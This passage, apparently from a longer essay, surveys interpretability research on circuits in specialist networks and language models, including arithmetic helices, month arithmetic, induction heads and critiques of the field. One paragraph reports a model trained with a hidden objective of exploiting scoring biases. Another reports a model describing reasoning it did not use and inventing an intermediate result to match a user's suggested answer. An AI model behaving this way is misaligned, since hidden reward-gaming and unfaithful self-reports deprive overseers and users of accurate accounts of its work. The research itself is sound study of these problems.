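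Here $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations, and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-2 circle separates odd numbers from even, and the period-10 circle tracks the last digit. In GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, attention brings the two numbers together, the middle layers build a helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this a form of the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described in a tiny network.

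They tested the helix by giving GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and then inserting the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for a general-purpose compression. The helix did worse than the compression on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. For the other two language models, the case for the Clock rests mainly on finding a helix for the sum, which is weaker evidence, as the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza had shown.

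Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case where the specialist's circuit would mislead an auditor. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in its later layers. It also represents the months in a circle, so one would expect it to turn six steps from August instead.

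The researchers checked this by copying part of the model's activations between questions. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied in the other direction, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. The extra hundred makes sense because the model represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the total, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

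The circles therefore carried over from the specialist, but its procedure for cyclic problems did not. Shi and colleagues place claims about features on a scale from showing that a property is present to explaining the network's computation, and the circle of months would rank low on it. This distinction affects predictions about errors. For the small network, passing December is no harder than passing any other point on the circle. But when the interval is at most one full cycle, Llama makes most of its mistakes on questions where the answer runs past the end of the cycle. It often computes the right sum but fails to convert it to the right month.

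Some circuits recur in language models of different sizes. One example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After "ABCAB", it finds the earlier B and predicts the letter that followed it, C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers worked out this circuit in a two-layer model and found a more complex version of the same principle in larger models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports attention heads of this kind in all eight small open models it examined, with scores of 0.87 or more, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But deleting the feed-forward part of the same layer did at least as much damage as deleting the head, so the head is only part of the mechanism.

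Because these are all language models, they show that a circuit can persist as models get larger, but not that a specialist model's circuit can also appear in a general model. Protein models also detect repeats, but nobody appears to have shown that they use the same circuit, or that a complete circuit from a chess, Go or protein network recurs in a frontier language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses modular addition and Othello-GPT as evidence about language models in general. The result for months shows why each such case needs its own check.

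### What a general model adds

A language model can reuse one circuit in situations that look unrelated. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that one feature in this circuit, used to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so adding 36 gives 1995. A researcher who studied the feature only on arithmetic problems would have missed these uses. This problem doesn't arise with a network trained only on addition.

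General models also represent facts about themselves and the people using them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features, active by default, that lead it to say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress these default features. This can happen even when a researcher's name is familiar but their work isn't, and the model may invent a paper. A chess engine always has to choose a move, so it doesn't need a feature that controls whether it answers.

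Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's auditing exercise. Features for the scoring biases it had learned to exploit were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were unrelated to the topic. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate", because one of the biases favoured chocolate in recipes. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, but suppressing them changed it to vegetables. The researchers suggest that looking for features tied to the assistant's role, which has no counterpart in a Go engine, could reveal a model's most strongly ingrained traits.

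A language model can also explain its answers in words, but the explanation may be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but its features had computed the sum differently. In another case, it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested and made up an intermediate result to fit. An auditor can take ideas about the model from its written reasoning and then check them against its activations.

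Most of these features can't be checked against a known correct answer, as an Othello model's features can be checked against the true board. No set of rules determines whether a model "knows" an answer or represents a request as harmful. Researchers can test whether changing a feature changes the model's answer, but not whether they have found all the features that matter.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

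Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting a detailed account of how frontier models work. They compare these models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of parameters into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An explanation that short would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, as an example of much effort producing little. After months of work, researchers identified components involved in one task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

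The point about rare cases is strong, and specialist models provide evidence for it. A short summary would omit exceptions like KataGo's loops and Leela's forgotten sacrifices. But that means the point applies to any complex network, not just to general models. The argument about compression applies mainly to complete explanations, and an auditor may only need to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues, whose results the AI Frontiers essay cites in its support, also think an imperfect understanding could be enough to detect deception. The simple method that beat their dictionaries was itself a probe of the model's activations, so the result is evidence against one tool, not against examining a model's internals.

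Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding and changing broad patterns of activation that correspond to traits such as honesty. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler methods work well for testing a hypothesis, but they think it is harder to come up with the right one. Their own wrong guess about rhymes is an example. Amodei is much more optimistic than either group. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years.

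Ladner and Althoff (2026) raise a more technical criticism in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested whether a dictionary of features gives the same interpretation when someone rewords a sentence. In their opening example, the most active features first describe growing a pathogen culture, but after a small change of wording they describe workplace culture. An auditor relying on these features would let a dangerous request through.

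They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. The score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists that share 15 features would score 15/25, or 0.6. The table shows averages across layers for two of the five models.

| Model and tool | One synonym | Whole sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
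| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The GPT-2 autoencoder was by far the least stable of the four, so the problem depends heavily on the tool and the model. Some of the change is also legitimate. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes, and a faithful autoencoder should reflect that. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, so they also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the GPT-2 autoencoders could depart from the model for any nearby input. The gap grew in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with this limit in mind reduced the gap by about 90%, but they could still prove stability for only two or three of the top 20 features.

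This problem doesn't arise for a chess engine that takes the board as input, because each position has only one encoding. It remains to some extent for Othello-GPT, since different move orders can lead to the same board.

### From language models to biology

Methods have also moved from language models to specialist models. Researchers were training sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023, and Simon and Zou applied them to protein models in 2024. Tsui and colleagues then traced circuits in protein models with the kind of transcoder that Anthropic had used on Claude.

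Amodei sees a scientific use for this work because AI systems have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions. A biologist can benefit from a very incomplete dictionary of features. One feature that reveals an unlabelled Nudix box is useful even if thousands of others remain unexplained, but an auditor who wants to rule out a flaw can't ignore those others.

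Reviewers of Simon and Zou's work in biology asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would have found the same Nudix box, much as Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether an ordinary probe would do as well as a dictionary. Biologists are in a better position to answer, because they can test a proposed binding site in the laboratory without knowing anything about the network it came from.
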